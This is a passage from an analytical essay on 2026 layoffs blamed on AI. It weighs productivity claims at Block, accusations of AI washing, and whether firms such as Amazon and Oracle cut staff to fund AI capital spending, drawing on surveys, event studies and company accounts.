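These projects suited AI unusually well. Engineer's Codex points out that when a team rewrites a program, the old version shows what the new one should do. Bun also already had a test suite with about a million checks. Someone designing a new product has no such reference. But Engineer's Codex adds that AI agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour, which tests may not cover.

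### What the tools could do in February

None of this evidence existed when Block cut its staff on 26 February 2026. Sumner did his work in May, using a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and Toub (2026) published *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* in September. These results can't show that AI was already doing the work of the people who left Block in February, but they can help readers judge Dorsey's forecast.

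A week after Block's announcement, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in mid-January, had a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One weakness of such estimates was that, as of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take.

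Dorsey says he saw the change for himself. Fortune (2026) reported in April that he and other leaders at Block tried AI tools over the holidays at the end of 2025 and agreed afterwards that the company could not stay the same size. The article names Opus 4.6 as one of the models that impressed them, but Anthropic did not release it until early February. Unless Block had early access, the leaders probably formed that view using older models, and Opus 4.6 would have strengthened it.

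Dorsey's forecast of what AI would be able to do has held up well. In mid-January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, and by March she thought that much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, but on a harder set of tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, someone following the evidence in February had good reason to expect rapid progress. Dorsey also predicted that a payments company with just under 6,000 people could do the work of one with over 10,000. Better AI models make that more likely, but only Block's own results can confirm it.

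### More output or fewer people

A firm whose staff become more productive can also keep them and produce more. If output per person rises by 50%, a firm that wants 50% more output needs the same number of people as before, while one that wants only 20% more needs 20% fewer.

The two rewrites illustrate the first possibility better than the second. Toub writes that a project of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Sumner had planned to keep fixing Bun's memory errors in its old language, because he could not justify spending a year on a rewrite with no visible benefit to users. Without AI, no team would have spent that year on either project, so AI made extra work worth doing rather than displacing a team. Engineer's Codex predicts the same for the small bugs and improvements that software teams never get to, since one engineer might now finish 10 or 20 of them in a week.

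How much extra output a firm wants depends on the kind of work. A software company can nearly always think of more features to build, but it has little use for extra payroll runs or compliance reports, so productivity gains in payroll or compliance are more likely to lead to job cuts. Hoecker's remark about doing "the same amount of work" with fewer people depends on demand staying fixed.

Block chose to do more with fewer people. On the day it announced the layoffs, it was forecasting 18% growth in gross profit for 2026, and its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, expected AI to widen profit margins, Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March. If gross profit is a fair measure of output, producing 18% more with 40% fewer people would require output per person to rise by about 97%.

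### Mollick's objection

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI at work, doubted that any AI tool could deliver a "sudden 50%+ efficiency gain" across a company. New tools usually spread unevenly, and people need time to learn them and to reorganize their work around them. Even a 50% rise in output per person would let a firm cut only a third of its staff while producing the same amount, and Block cut a larger share than that.

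Dorsey could reply that the productivity gains were gradual and only the layoffs were sudden. Ahuja traced the decision to advances in AI over 18 months, and a company can become more productive month by month without changing its headcount, then cut staff all at once. Block also didn't need equal gains in every department. Ahuja said that there was no company-wide percentage target and that leaders built their plans from the ground up. Dorsey described asking for the "minimal number of people" needed to keep the service running, then to satisfy regulators, then to meet the company's growth commitments.

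This answers the objection about suddenness, but it weakens the claim that AI was the cause. Any company that asks how few people it needs will find some it can do without, whether or not it uses AI. To isolate AI's effect, Block's leaders would have had to estimate how few people they needed both with the new tools and without them.

Block's own productivity figure also doesn't account for the whole cut. Ahuja said in February that "developer velocity" had risen more than 40% since September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M*. Even if everyone at Block, not only its developers, had become 40% more productive, the company could have cut only 29% of its staff without reducing output, and it cut at least 40%. It must have cut the other jobs because it expected further gains, stopped doing some of the work, or already had more people than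 it needed.

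## The case that AI is a cover for ordinary cost-cutting

Block's own productivity figure could account for only part of its February cut. Critics of AI washing think ordinary cost-cutting explains the rest, at Block and at most other firms that blame AI. They say technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap and demand for online services was booming. Growth then slowed and interest rates rose. In their view, firms that had openly blamed over-hiring for their 2023 layoffs were still cutting for similar reasons in 2026, but now gave AI as a more flattering explanation.

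Paul Osterman, an emeritus professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, calls AI "a perfect excuse to justify big layoffs", according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI washing gives CEOs cover to cut jobs without taking the blame*. Fabian Stephany, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told CNBC in October 2025 that he was "really skeptical" that efficiency gains lay behind the layoffs of the time, as Slashdot's *Is AI Responsible for Job Cuts* recounts. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, said that some of the firms making way for AI "may have overhired, or they may be losing market share". He was speaking to the New York Times for an article republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI replacing tech workers or providing an excuse for job cuts?*

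### Pressures that have nothing to do with AI

Several of the companies citing AI had obvious business problems. Meta had backed away from its virtual-reality "metaverse", which had cost it about $80 billion, and Coinbase was facing a slump in cryptocurrency. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had made a profit in only three quarters since going public in 2017. When its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, laid off 1,000 people in April 2026, he cited both the need for profit and the efficiency of small teams using AI.

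Falling share prices were another source of pressure. LeadDev notes that Block and Atlassian both made their cuts after steep falls in their shares. Technology firms often pay staff partly in shares, and when the price falls, they need more shares to provide the same pay. Giving an employee $100,000 of stock takes 1,000 shares at $100 each but 2,000 at $50. The extra shares dilute existing owners' stakes, and buying shares back to prevent this uses cash. Employing fewer people reduces these costs regardless of what the firm's AI tools can do.

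The broadest evidence of financial strain comes from analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, who matched recent layoff announcements with companies' accounts. Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, reports that the firms announcing layoffs had faster growth in debt, interest costs and capital spending, and slower growth in profit, than comparable companies in their industries. Most of the recent increase in layoffs came from firms that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring around automation. The analysts suspected that the real reason at many of these firms was a need to offset rising interest costs and falling profitability.

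The growth in capital spending is harder to interpret, since some of it could be for AI data centres. A firm that borrows to build data centres and then lays people off to pay the interest is cutting costs, but might not have needed to without AI.

Over-hiring is also a weaker explanation for layoffs in 2026 than it was in 2023. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (May 2026) reports that larger technology firms have already shrunk back to their long-run employment trends. Critics can reply that a trend set when interest rates were low may be too high now that they have risen. Financial distress doesn't explain every company's layoffs either. Meta cut 8,000 people after a quarter in which it earned nearly $27 billion.

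### Firms without the software

J.P. Gownder of Forrester focuses his criticism more on technology than on budgets. His team spent months asking companies that announced AI-driven layoffs whether they had a mature AI system running at scale that could replace the people leaving. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," he says in IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*. Axios also found that Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify had apparently given no concrete figures for AI productivity on earnings calls before announcing their cuts or restructurings.

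If a company answers no to Gownder's question, AI hasn't replaced the workers it cut, but that doesn't show the real motive was financial. A manager who sincerely expects AI to do the work next year would also answer no. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* defines AI washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation", so by its own definition Forrester has to show that the motive was financial as well as that the software is missing.

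Estimates of how many jobs AI eliminated in 2025 vary in how strongly they support the critics. Gartner's *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026), which advises heads of communications, attributes less than 1% of layoffs directly to AI productivity gains. Employers cited AI as the reason for 4.5% of the job cuts that Challenger counted in 2025. If the two percentages covered the same cuts, productivity gains would explain less than a quarter of those blamed on AI.

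The Daily Upside reports that Forrester estimates AI and automation eliminated fewer than 100,000 US jobs in 2025, and Gownder says the headlines make the losses sound larger. But employers blamed AI for only about 55,000 cuts that year, so Forrester's estimate is consistent with all of them telling the truth.

Analysts also disagree about how likely AI is to replace workers at technology firms. Michael O'Grady of Forrester compared workers' knowledge, skills and abilities with what recent AI models could do. He told LeadDev that computing and mathematical occupations made up "quite a small share" of the jobs AI was likely to make redundant, and that many cuts blamed on AI could therefore be about profits. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Axios that claims of AI layoffs are most credible at large technology companies, because they already use AI heavily. Both could be right,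 because O'Grady found higher risks in office administration, sales and finance, and large technology firms employ many people in those jobs too. His estimate also predates most of the progress AI made at coding during 2026.

In a January briefing, the consultancy Oxford Economics said it suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (described in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). It reasoned that if AI were replacing labour on a large scale, output per worker across the economy would be growing faster, but growth generally had not sped up.

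National productivity is a reasonable test of whether AI is replacing workers on a large scale, but it can't show whether particular firms were honest about why they cut jobs. Between 1.5 and 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs each month, so the cuts blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2025 came to about 0.3% of all job losses in that period. Even if AI had caused all of those cuts, national productivity would hardly have changed.

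### Why a firm would name AI

Critics attribute several motives to executives, some with much better evidence than others. The motive they cite most often is avoiding blame. Tamas Hevizi, chief strategy officer at the software company Tungsten Automation, told Quartz that citing AI is easier than admitting that leaders "misread demand, overspent on AI pilots, or, more simply, hit hard times". Jason Schloetzer, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, added that the explanation is hard to disprove because AI does have complex effects on work. This motive should be strongest where the executives making the cuts also did the hiring, as Dorsey did at Block.

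A second possible motive is to avoid a political quarrel over tariffs. *50,000 Workers Were Told AI Took Their Jobs. Was It Really 'AI-Washing'?* (Small, 2026) lists tariffs among the reasons for layoffs that firms may prefer not to discuss. A US company that blames tariffs is publicly criticizing Trump administration policy, while one that blames AI offends nobody in government. In a September 2025 survey of 1,000 US business leaders by the website Resume.org, 39% of companies making or planning layoffs cited tariffs and trade policy, against 35% for AI (*6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026*, 2025). But the survey doesn't show that any of them publicly gave a different reason. The motive also fits manufacturers and retailers better than Block or Atlassian, which mostly sell software and services.

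Executives may also want to look innovative, or at least not slow. Michael Ni, an analyst at Constellation Research, told The Daily Upside that chief executives must persuade investors "that they are not falling behind". Companies mentioned AI on 331 earnings calls for the fourth quarter of 2025, the most in ten years and more than double the five-year average of 149. In February 2026, investors sold shares in software, legal-information and financial companies that they thought AI might make obsolete. Executives at these companies had good reason to present layoffs as proof that they were using AI rather than as a sign that AI was hurting sales.

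The Dutch company ASML cut 1,700 jobs in January while reporting strong results, and it did not attribute the cuts to AI. Its finance chief said the aim was to reduce layers and let engineers do their work. ASML makes the machines that produce advanced chips, so it had little need to convince investors that it would benefit from AI.

Copying is harder to establish. In May 2026 Avishai Abrahami, the head of the website-building company Wix, said it had to become "a faster, leaner, and flatter organization". Fortune (2026) noted that this closely resembled Dorsey's "smaller and flatter" teams at Block, and found similar language at Snap and Atlassian. But Osterman told Fortune that executives had been calling for smaller, more productive teams for 20 years, so the shared wording may just be common management language. Even if Wix borrowed Block's phrases, it could have had its own reasons for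 the cuts.

Mo Bitar, a software developer and company founder, suggests that talk of AI also helps employers bargain, because workers who think a machine could replace them may be less likely to ask for a raise or change jobs. Briggs told Axios that this made sense in the near term, though productivity gains have tended to raise wages in the past.

Some employers instead have an incentive to play down AI's role in layoffs. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that firms have reasons both to over-report and to under-report AI layoffs, and the denials of August 2026 suggest that the reasons to under-report had grown stronger. Resume Genius, another résumé company, surveyed 1,000 recently laid-off US workers and found that 53% thought AI or automation had contributed to their layoff, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's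 *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026). The other 31% only suspected it, and people who have been reading about AI layoffs for months may well be wrong to suspect AI.

### The survey of hiring managers

The critics' most quoted statistic comes from a December 2025 Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers. According to the business association NJBIA, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial reasons do. Resume.org sells help with résumés and gains publicity from striking findings about the job market, so a survey by a more neutral body would be stronger evidence.

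The wording doesn't support the common reading of the result as a confession by most companies. Emphasizing one true reason over another is spin, which is different from inventing a reason. HRTech Edge says managers do this "even when financial constraints are the primary driver", a stronger claim than the statement that NJBIA and The Daily Upside quote. The statement also covers hiring freezes, where AI's influence is easier to believe. Hiring managers rarely write letters to shareholders, so their answers are better evidence of how firms explain cuts internally than of what lies behind announcements like Dorsey's.

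HRTech Edge reports that 45% of the managers in the survey said AI had had little or no impact on staffing levels. If all 1,000 managers answered both questions, at least 4% must have emphasized AI even though it had made little or no difference, because the 59% who emphasize AI and this 45% add up to 104%. The overlap could be as large as 45%, so the share of managers whose answers amount to AI washing is between 4% and 45%.

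### Whether investors reward the explanation

Many critics assume that firms cite AI because doing so raises their share price. Scott Dylan, founder of the investment fund NexaTech Ventures, told Quartz that this was "the blunt answer" to why chief executives do it. Block's shares jumped after the February announcement, which seemed to confirm this view.

Economists test such claims with an event study, which measures how far a share price moved beyond what the wider market would predict. They call the difference the *abnormal return*. In a common version:

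abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α (alpha) is its average return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a period before the announcement. Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If the market rises 2% on the day of a layoff announcement, the share should rise 3%. If it rises 5%, the abnormal return is 2%. Averaging over many announcements cancels out much of the effect of unrelated news about each company.

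The jump in Block's share price can't show that investors rewarded the AI explanation, because the company also forecast 18% growth in gross profit that day, and the layoffs would save a lot of money. If each of the 4,000 jobs cost a hypothetical $200,000 a year, Block would save $800 million a year whether or not anyone believed Dorsey about AI.

Shares of Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had a similar jump in May. LatestLY reports that they rose 13% after the company announced about 4,000 layoffs, and cites this as an example of how AI washing can soften the market's reaction. But Cisco also announced record quarterly revenue the same day, according to 560 The Answer's *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI*.

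The supposed reward looks less convincing across a larger group of companies. When Axios compared Block, Coinbase, Pinterest and Shopify in May, only Block's shares had outperformed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since the start of the year. The comparison is crude because Coinbase had only just announced its layoffs, so its performance that year mostly reflected earlier events.

CNBC followed 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, down about 25% on average, Briefs reports. This average excludes the other ten companies, and the figures are raw price changes over periods of different lengths. Salesforce, for example, had fallen about 32% since September 2025, but investors had sold software shares in general over that period.

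In a larger test, Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Ma (2026) writes in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that the average return after AI layoff announcements was close to zero, and that the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. He names Block as one of the exceptions.

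Goldman's analysts found that shares of companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons for layoffs, including automation, fell by an average of 2%, and those that cited restructuring did even worse. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) describes the 2% as underperformance against the broader market, meaning the shares' return minus the market's. Investors had tended to reward layoffs that companies presented as strategic, so they had apparently stopped believing the explanations.

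These results contradict the claim that investors reliably reward firms for AI layoffs, but neither rules out a benefit from citing AI. A zero return might still be a good outcome if the same layoffs would have lowered the share price by 3% had the firm admitted to weak sales. To measure the effect of the explanation itself, researchers would have to compare layoffs of similar size, at firms in similar financial health, that differed only in the stated reason.

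Executives may cite AI to please investors even if doing so doesn't work. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune that they do so "because that's what they think investors want to hear". He compared this with earlier "phantom layoffs", which firms announced to raise their share prices but never carried out. Share prices stopped rising in response once investors noticed. In CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear* in November 2026, Cappelli still described some AI layoff announcements as spin for investors.

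### Employees' knowledge and trust

Falsely blaming AI for layoffs is risky because employees can often tell, which is a reason to doubt that executives do it lightly. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, said that employees tend to know how much their employer uses AI, and that blaming AI for layoffs when they haven't seen it in their daily work "can certainly lead to mistrust", according to the firm. Former Block employees publicly disputed Dorsey's account, LeadDev reports. Vinny Costa, an engineer who worked at a large gaming company until the end of 2025, told LeadDev that AI coding tools there had created more work for managers and analysts, who had more decisions to make and more meetings to attend.

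Staff testimony is strong evidence about whether AI has already replaced workers, but weak evidence about whether a company cut jobs to fund AI spending or because it expects AI to do the work later. A support agent, for example, knows whether software is answering customers' questions but can't tell whether the finance department needed the money for chips or whether a system due next year will do the job.

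Many workers distrusted AI as an explanation for layoffs even before Block used it. In a Harris Poll survey for INTOO, a career-services company, nearly 70% thought employers often used "AI layoffs" as an excuse for cost-cutting, and 76% thought better management could have avoided most recent layoffs (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026, *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse*).

Citing AI can also make it harder for a company to benefit from AI. Ma's team analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became sharply more negative after companies announced AI layoffs. Firms whose employees felt better about AI also tended to be more productive, while managers' optimism on earnings calls had no significant relationship with productivity. Ma concludes that hostility among staff cancels out some of AI's gains. The link with productivity could also arise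 because people at struggling firms dislike everything their managers introduce, but the drop after layoffs is harder to explain that way.

### Legal risk

US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts. A shareholder who sues for fraud generally has to show that a statement was false or misleading, that it mattered to investors, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that relying on it caused a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can also bring a case and does not have to prove that anyone lost money.

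The legal risk depends heavily on what the company says. "AI now does the work of these 1,000 people" describes the present, so documents and witnesses could disprove it. "We expect AI to do this work" is a forecast, and the law protects many forecasts from shareholder lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and warns of the specific risks. Cappelli says that many announcements, read closely, are forecasts, even when the headline attributes the layoffs to AI outright.

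Shareholders would also struggle to prove a loss. If AI layoff announcements leave share prices unchanged on average, most shareholders can't easily argue that a false explanation made them overpay. Block's shareholders could point to a jump in the share price, but they would have to separate the effect of the AI claim from the effects of the savings and the profit forecast, and then show that the shares fell when the truth came out.

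Regulators have already punished AI washing in its older sense of false claims about a company's use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. A case about layoffs would require evidence of why a company cut jobs as well as what its software could do. In Bracewell's summary, Shargel warns of possible "serious repercussions" but names no regulator or shareholder who has acted over the stated reason for a layoff.

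Employees can also use an inconsistent explanation against a company. Kelsey Szamet, an employment lawyer in Los Angeles, told LeadDev that publicly blaming AI while discussing cost cuts in internal messages "raises issues" for a firm. A worker who alleges age discrimination, for instance, could cite the mismatch as evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. Szamet advises companies to cite AI only if they can point to concrete changes it has made to their organization.

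Schloetzer thinks companies should publish a breakdown of the reasons for layoffs. In his example, a firm cutting 500 positions would attribute about 150 to automating specific back-office work and the other 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. He says investors "can handle complexity". Such a breakdown would be more useful than a general reference to AI, but it would also give employees, shareholders and their lawyers precise figures to check.

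## The case that firms cut staff to pay for AI or in expectation of it

People who hold the third view agree with the critics that AI usually wasn't doing the work of the people laid off. They still think AI caused many of the cuts, because firms needed money to invest in it or expected it to do the work later. If they are right, an executive who blames AI for a layoff may be telling the truth even if the company has no software that could replace anyone.

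In his University of Sydney essay, Uri Gal distinguishes cuts that higher productivity makes possible from cuts that fund AI, and uses Meta as his example of the second kind. When he wrote, the company was reportedly planning its layoffs while committing $600 billion to building data centres and recruiting AI researchers. He writes that the people leaving "are subsidising the AI bet their employer is making on the future".

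Brad Conger, chief investment officer at the investment firm Hirtle Callaghan, similarly told Fortune (2026) that companies were offsetting their AI spending by holding down labour costs. His firm had bought five AI products in six months, and he thought AI was better at "little functions". One investment firm's experience is weak evidence about software companies, where AI is more useful, but Conger's argument about budgets doesn't depend on how good the tools are.

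Andy Challenger made the same point when he said the money for the roles was going to AI. His firm's count of AI-attributed job cuts has included cuts made to fund AI work from early on. Fortune (2024) reported that the count, then about 4,600, covered both jobs cut because AI had replaced tasks and jobs cut to free up money to hire people with AI experience. In the second case, the savings go to other workers rather than to chips or buildings.

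### What the largest companies are spending

In March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were together planning to put $650 billion into AI over the coming year, according to the BBC report carried by Capital FM. Their plans grew after that. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how much each company expects to spend on long-lived assets in 2026:

| Company | January forecast | July forecast | October forecast |
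|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not to save money. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs puts companies' worldwide AI-related capital spending for 2026 at more than $1 trillion.

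Some of this money will go to things other than AI. When Amazon announced its $200 billion plan, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned robotics and satellites as well as AI and chips. He also said the money would go "predominantly" to the company's cloud unit and be spent mostly on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026).

Two finance chiefs linked AI spending to savings elsewhere. Amazon's finance chief told investors in February that the company would "work very hard to offset that with efficiencies and cost reductions". Anat Ashkenazi of Google said that the more capital the company could "free up within the organisation to invest", the better it could drive future growth. Neither remark mentions layoffs, and a company can also save by running its servers more efficiently or paying its suppliers less. But payroll is typically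 a technology firm's largest expense, which makes it an obvious place to look for savings. The remarks are good evidence that AI spending put managers under pressure to save, but weaker evidence that it led to any particular job cut.

Software companies that don't build data centres on this scale have given similar explanations. Autodesk said it was redirecting investment towards AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2026, mostly in sales, according to The Irish Times. It gave much the same reason for its cuts a year earlier.

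### How much Amazon's job cuts could pay for

Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in its October and January rounds. Suppose each job cost the company $200,000 to $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and other expenses. This range is an assumption, not a figure from Amazon's accounts. The savings would then be:

- 30,000 × $200,000 = $6 billion a year
- 30,000 × $250,000 = $7.5 billion a year

That is 3% to 4% of the $200 billion Amazon originally planned to spend in 2026, and about 3% of the $220 billion it planned by July. The savings look larger next to the planned increase in spending and Amazon's free cash flow. Amazon spent roughly $130 billion on property and equipment in 2025, so its original plan was an increase of about $70 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was $11.2 billion in 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Amazon.com, Inc.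 Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, down from $38.2 billion in 2024.

| Amazon's estimated payroll savings compared with | Amount | Savings as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capital spending planned for 2026, as of February | $200bn | 3–4% |
| Planned increase over 2025 | about $70bn | 9–11% |
| Free cash flow in 2025 | $11.2bn | 54–67% |

Payroll savings also recur each year. At an interest rate of 6%, savings of $6 billion a year would cover the interest on $100 billion of debt. Severance pay and tax would reduce the benefit, but comparing the savings with one year's spending can still understate how much job cuts help a company that borrows to finance data centres.

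Even so, Amazon could almost certainly have built the same data centres and kept the 30,000 employees. Between January and July it raised its spending plan by $20 billion, about three years' worth of the estimated payroll savings.

That doesn't settle whether Amazon cut these jobs to help pay for AI, which depends on whether it would have kept them if it had not been spending so much on AI. A company facing a very large bill can look for savings everywhere, even ones that cover only a small part of it.

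Technology investor Terrence Rohan told the BBC that big technology firms were "playing a game of inches", in which even a slight improvement helps. This explains why Amazon would bother to save 3% or 4%. But a company that takes every chance to save money would probably have made these cuts without AI too, so Rohan's point also fits the critics' view that they were ordinary cuts.

Anne Hoecker of Bain linked the layoffs more clearly to AI. She said they might not "make much of a dent in that bill", but that they show "some discipline" to investors worried about the cost of AI. Without the AI spending, executives would have had less reason to reassure investors. Investors were worried enough that Amazon's shares had their biggest fall in six months after it announced the $200 billion plan, when analysts had expected about $150 billion.

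That fall in Amazon's share price came only about a week after it announced 16,000 job cuts, so if Amazon meant the layoffs to signal discipline, they didn't prevent it. A Financial Times analysis carried by The Irish Times found that fewer than half of AI-related job-cut announcements over the past year were followed by a rise in the company's share price the next day. Over the 30 trading days after an announcement, shares in companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. Many of these were software companies whose shares were already under pressure, so the layoffs may not have caused the poor performance.

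### Oracle

The funding explanation is stronger for Oracle, a database and cloud computing company that builds data centres for customers such as OpenAI, because its AI spending is much larger relative to its income. Oracle (2026) reported that its capital spending rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion in the financial year that ended on 31 May 2026, mainly because it was expanding its data centres. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash, $23.7 billion less than its capital spending. It borrowed $43 billion by selling notes, and its interest costs rose by 29% to $4.6 billion. Over the same year, its workforce fell from about 162,000 to 141,000.

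Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen had suggested such cuts in advance. They estimated that Oracle's deal with OpenAI could require $156 billion of capital spending, and that cutting up to 30,000 jobs might free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash, Capacity (2026) reported on 2 February. Fortune (2026) reported that by early March Oracle's shares had fallen about 20% since the start of the year, partly because of its heavy borrowing and negative free cash flow. The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026) reported that employees in several countries woke up to termination emails on 31 March.

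TD Cowen's estimate of the savings looks high. For 30,000 jobs, it works out at $267,000 to $333,000 each. Oracle's operating expenses for the year, excluding restructuring and the amortization of intangible assets, were only about $285,000 per employee, including the cost of running its data centres. About two thirds of its remaining staff work outside the United States, often in countries where pay is lower.

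Having 21,000 fewer employees would save Oracle $4.2 billion to $5.3 billion a year, assuming the same $200,000 to $250,000 per job as for Amazon. That is 8% to 9% of its capital spending, or 18% to 22% of the gap between its spending and the cash from its operations. The savings couldn't pay for the data centres, but they roughly equal Oracle's annual interest bill, so they could cover much of the cost of the borrowing.

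Most of those savings would come after the financial year in which Oracle made the cuts. Oracle spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs that year, up from $374 million the year before, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026). Because many people left only in the last two months, the layoffs may have cost more than they saved that year.

Oracle's account partly supports the funding explanation. The company said that most of the initiatives in its restructuring plan were meant to support its cloud business, and that investments, including some in cloud infrastructure, offset part of the savings. But money saved on payroll can be used for any purpose. Oracle also paid shareholders $5.8 billion in dividends that year, more than the estimated annual savings from the job cuts, so its accounts alone can't rule out the possibility that it cut jobs to protect the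 dividend.

Stan (2026), in *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI*, reads the same annual report as an unusually candid admission that AI is replacing workers. Oracle writes that its adoption of AI technologies has "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". But this appears in a section on business risks, after Oracle attributes workforce changes to new management, product changes, poor performance, strategy and acquisitions. Oracle doesn't say how many jobs were lost for each reason.

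Other reports suggest that Oracle's layoffs included every kind of cut. Stan writes that AI agents reportedly took over the work of 47 database administrators in Austin, which would be a replacement cut. Bloomberg (2026) reported before the March layoffs that Oracle would target some roles it expected to need less because of AI, which makes those cuts anticipatory. The largest cuts, an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 jobs, were at Oracle Health, which Oracle built on its $28.3 billion purchase of the medical-records company Cerner. Constellation Research notes that Oracle may have been trimming its workforce after that acquisition, an ordinary reason for layoffs.

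Oracle largely spared its cloud infrastructure and AI teams, and some of them grew. It kept shifting staff toward these areas after the financial year ended. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* described reports of further cuts in August, when the company had already spent most of a $2.1 billion restructuring budget. *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026) reported another round in September, while Oracle was still hiring for AI and data-centre roles.

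One would expect this pattern if Oracle were cutting jobs to fund AI, but companies also move staff towards growing businesses when money isn't tight. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose by 77% in the year, while its revenue from software licences fell. Funding is a more convincing explanation at Oracle than at Amazon because of the size of Oracle's cash shortfall. Its contracts obliged it to keep building, and it could not pay for the construction out of its own income.

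### Cuts based on a forecast

When a firm cuts staff in expectation of AI, its explanation is hard to call honest or false. A manager who says that AI will do a team's work next year is making a prediction that nobody can check when the team leaves. The explanation is honest if the manager believes the prediction and dishonest if not, regardless of whether AI later does the work.

Jack Dorsey said of Block's layoffs that he "wanted to get ahead of it". His forecast of rapid AI progress has held up well, but that can't show which of Block's jobs AI would make unnecessary.

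The cut can also help make the forecast come true. Suppose a company dismisses 40 of its 100 customer-support agents because it expects AI to handle 40% of enquiries within a year. The remaining 60 can't keep up, so managers put the AI system into service early, let it answer questions that would once have gone to a person, and close the telephone line. A year later, AI handles 40% of enquiries. If the company had kept all its agents, it might have judged the system good enough for only 20%.

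From outside, this result looks the same as an accurate forecast. The difference would appear in service quality, such as how long customers wait and how often they have to ask again. Some executives would see the pressure to adapt as a benefit, in line with Kristina McElheran's argument for irreversible change. But because of that pressure, a company's later use of AI is poor evidence that it needed fewer people when it made the cut.

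A firm that says it cut staff in expectation of AI and later rehires people may have invented that explanation, or it may have believed a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

Another problem with these explanations is that expecting AI to do the work next year is usually not a reason to dismiss people now. Suppose an employee costs $200,000 a year and does work worth $250,000. If the firm dismisses that person a year before the software is ready, it loses $50,000.

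Cutting jobs before AI can do the work makes financial sense if the work is worth less than it costs, if colleagues can take it over, or if the firm badly needs cash. If the work wasn't worth its cost, the firm had a reason to cut the job without AI. If colleagues can take it over only because AI has made them faster, AI has partly replaced the worker. If the firm needs cash, what it needs the cash for matters more than its forecast for AI. Notice periods and the time people take to change their habits can justify cutting some months ahead, but hardly years. A company that cuts long before its software is ready therefore probably has another motive as well, even if its forecast is sincere.

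Executives in the US and Europe polled for a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, published in February, expected AI to reduce headcount by only 0.7% over the next three years, according to The Irish Times. This is compatible with the survey in which 60% of executives said they had already made cuts in anticipation of AI, provided most of those cuts were small. A cut of 10% or more is much harder to reconcile with that forecast, unless AI can do far more of the firm's work than it can at most firms. That may well be true of technology companies, but they should be able to explain which work that is.

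A former Oracle strategist, whom The Irish Times calls only Lindsay, said that staff were "encouraged – pressured" to use AI and believed they were training a system that would replace them. She is in a legal dispute with Oracle, and her account doesn't show that the system worked. But if her account is accurate, Oracle was trying to automate some of the work before it cut the jobs, which a company using AI only as an excuse would have little reason to do.

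### What a firm would have to disclose

Jason Schloetzer's proposal that firms should publish how many jobs they cut for each reason would help, but readers would still have to trust the firm's classification. To check it, they would need some of the facts behind it, for each large team that lost jobs:

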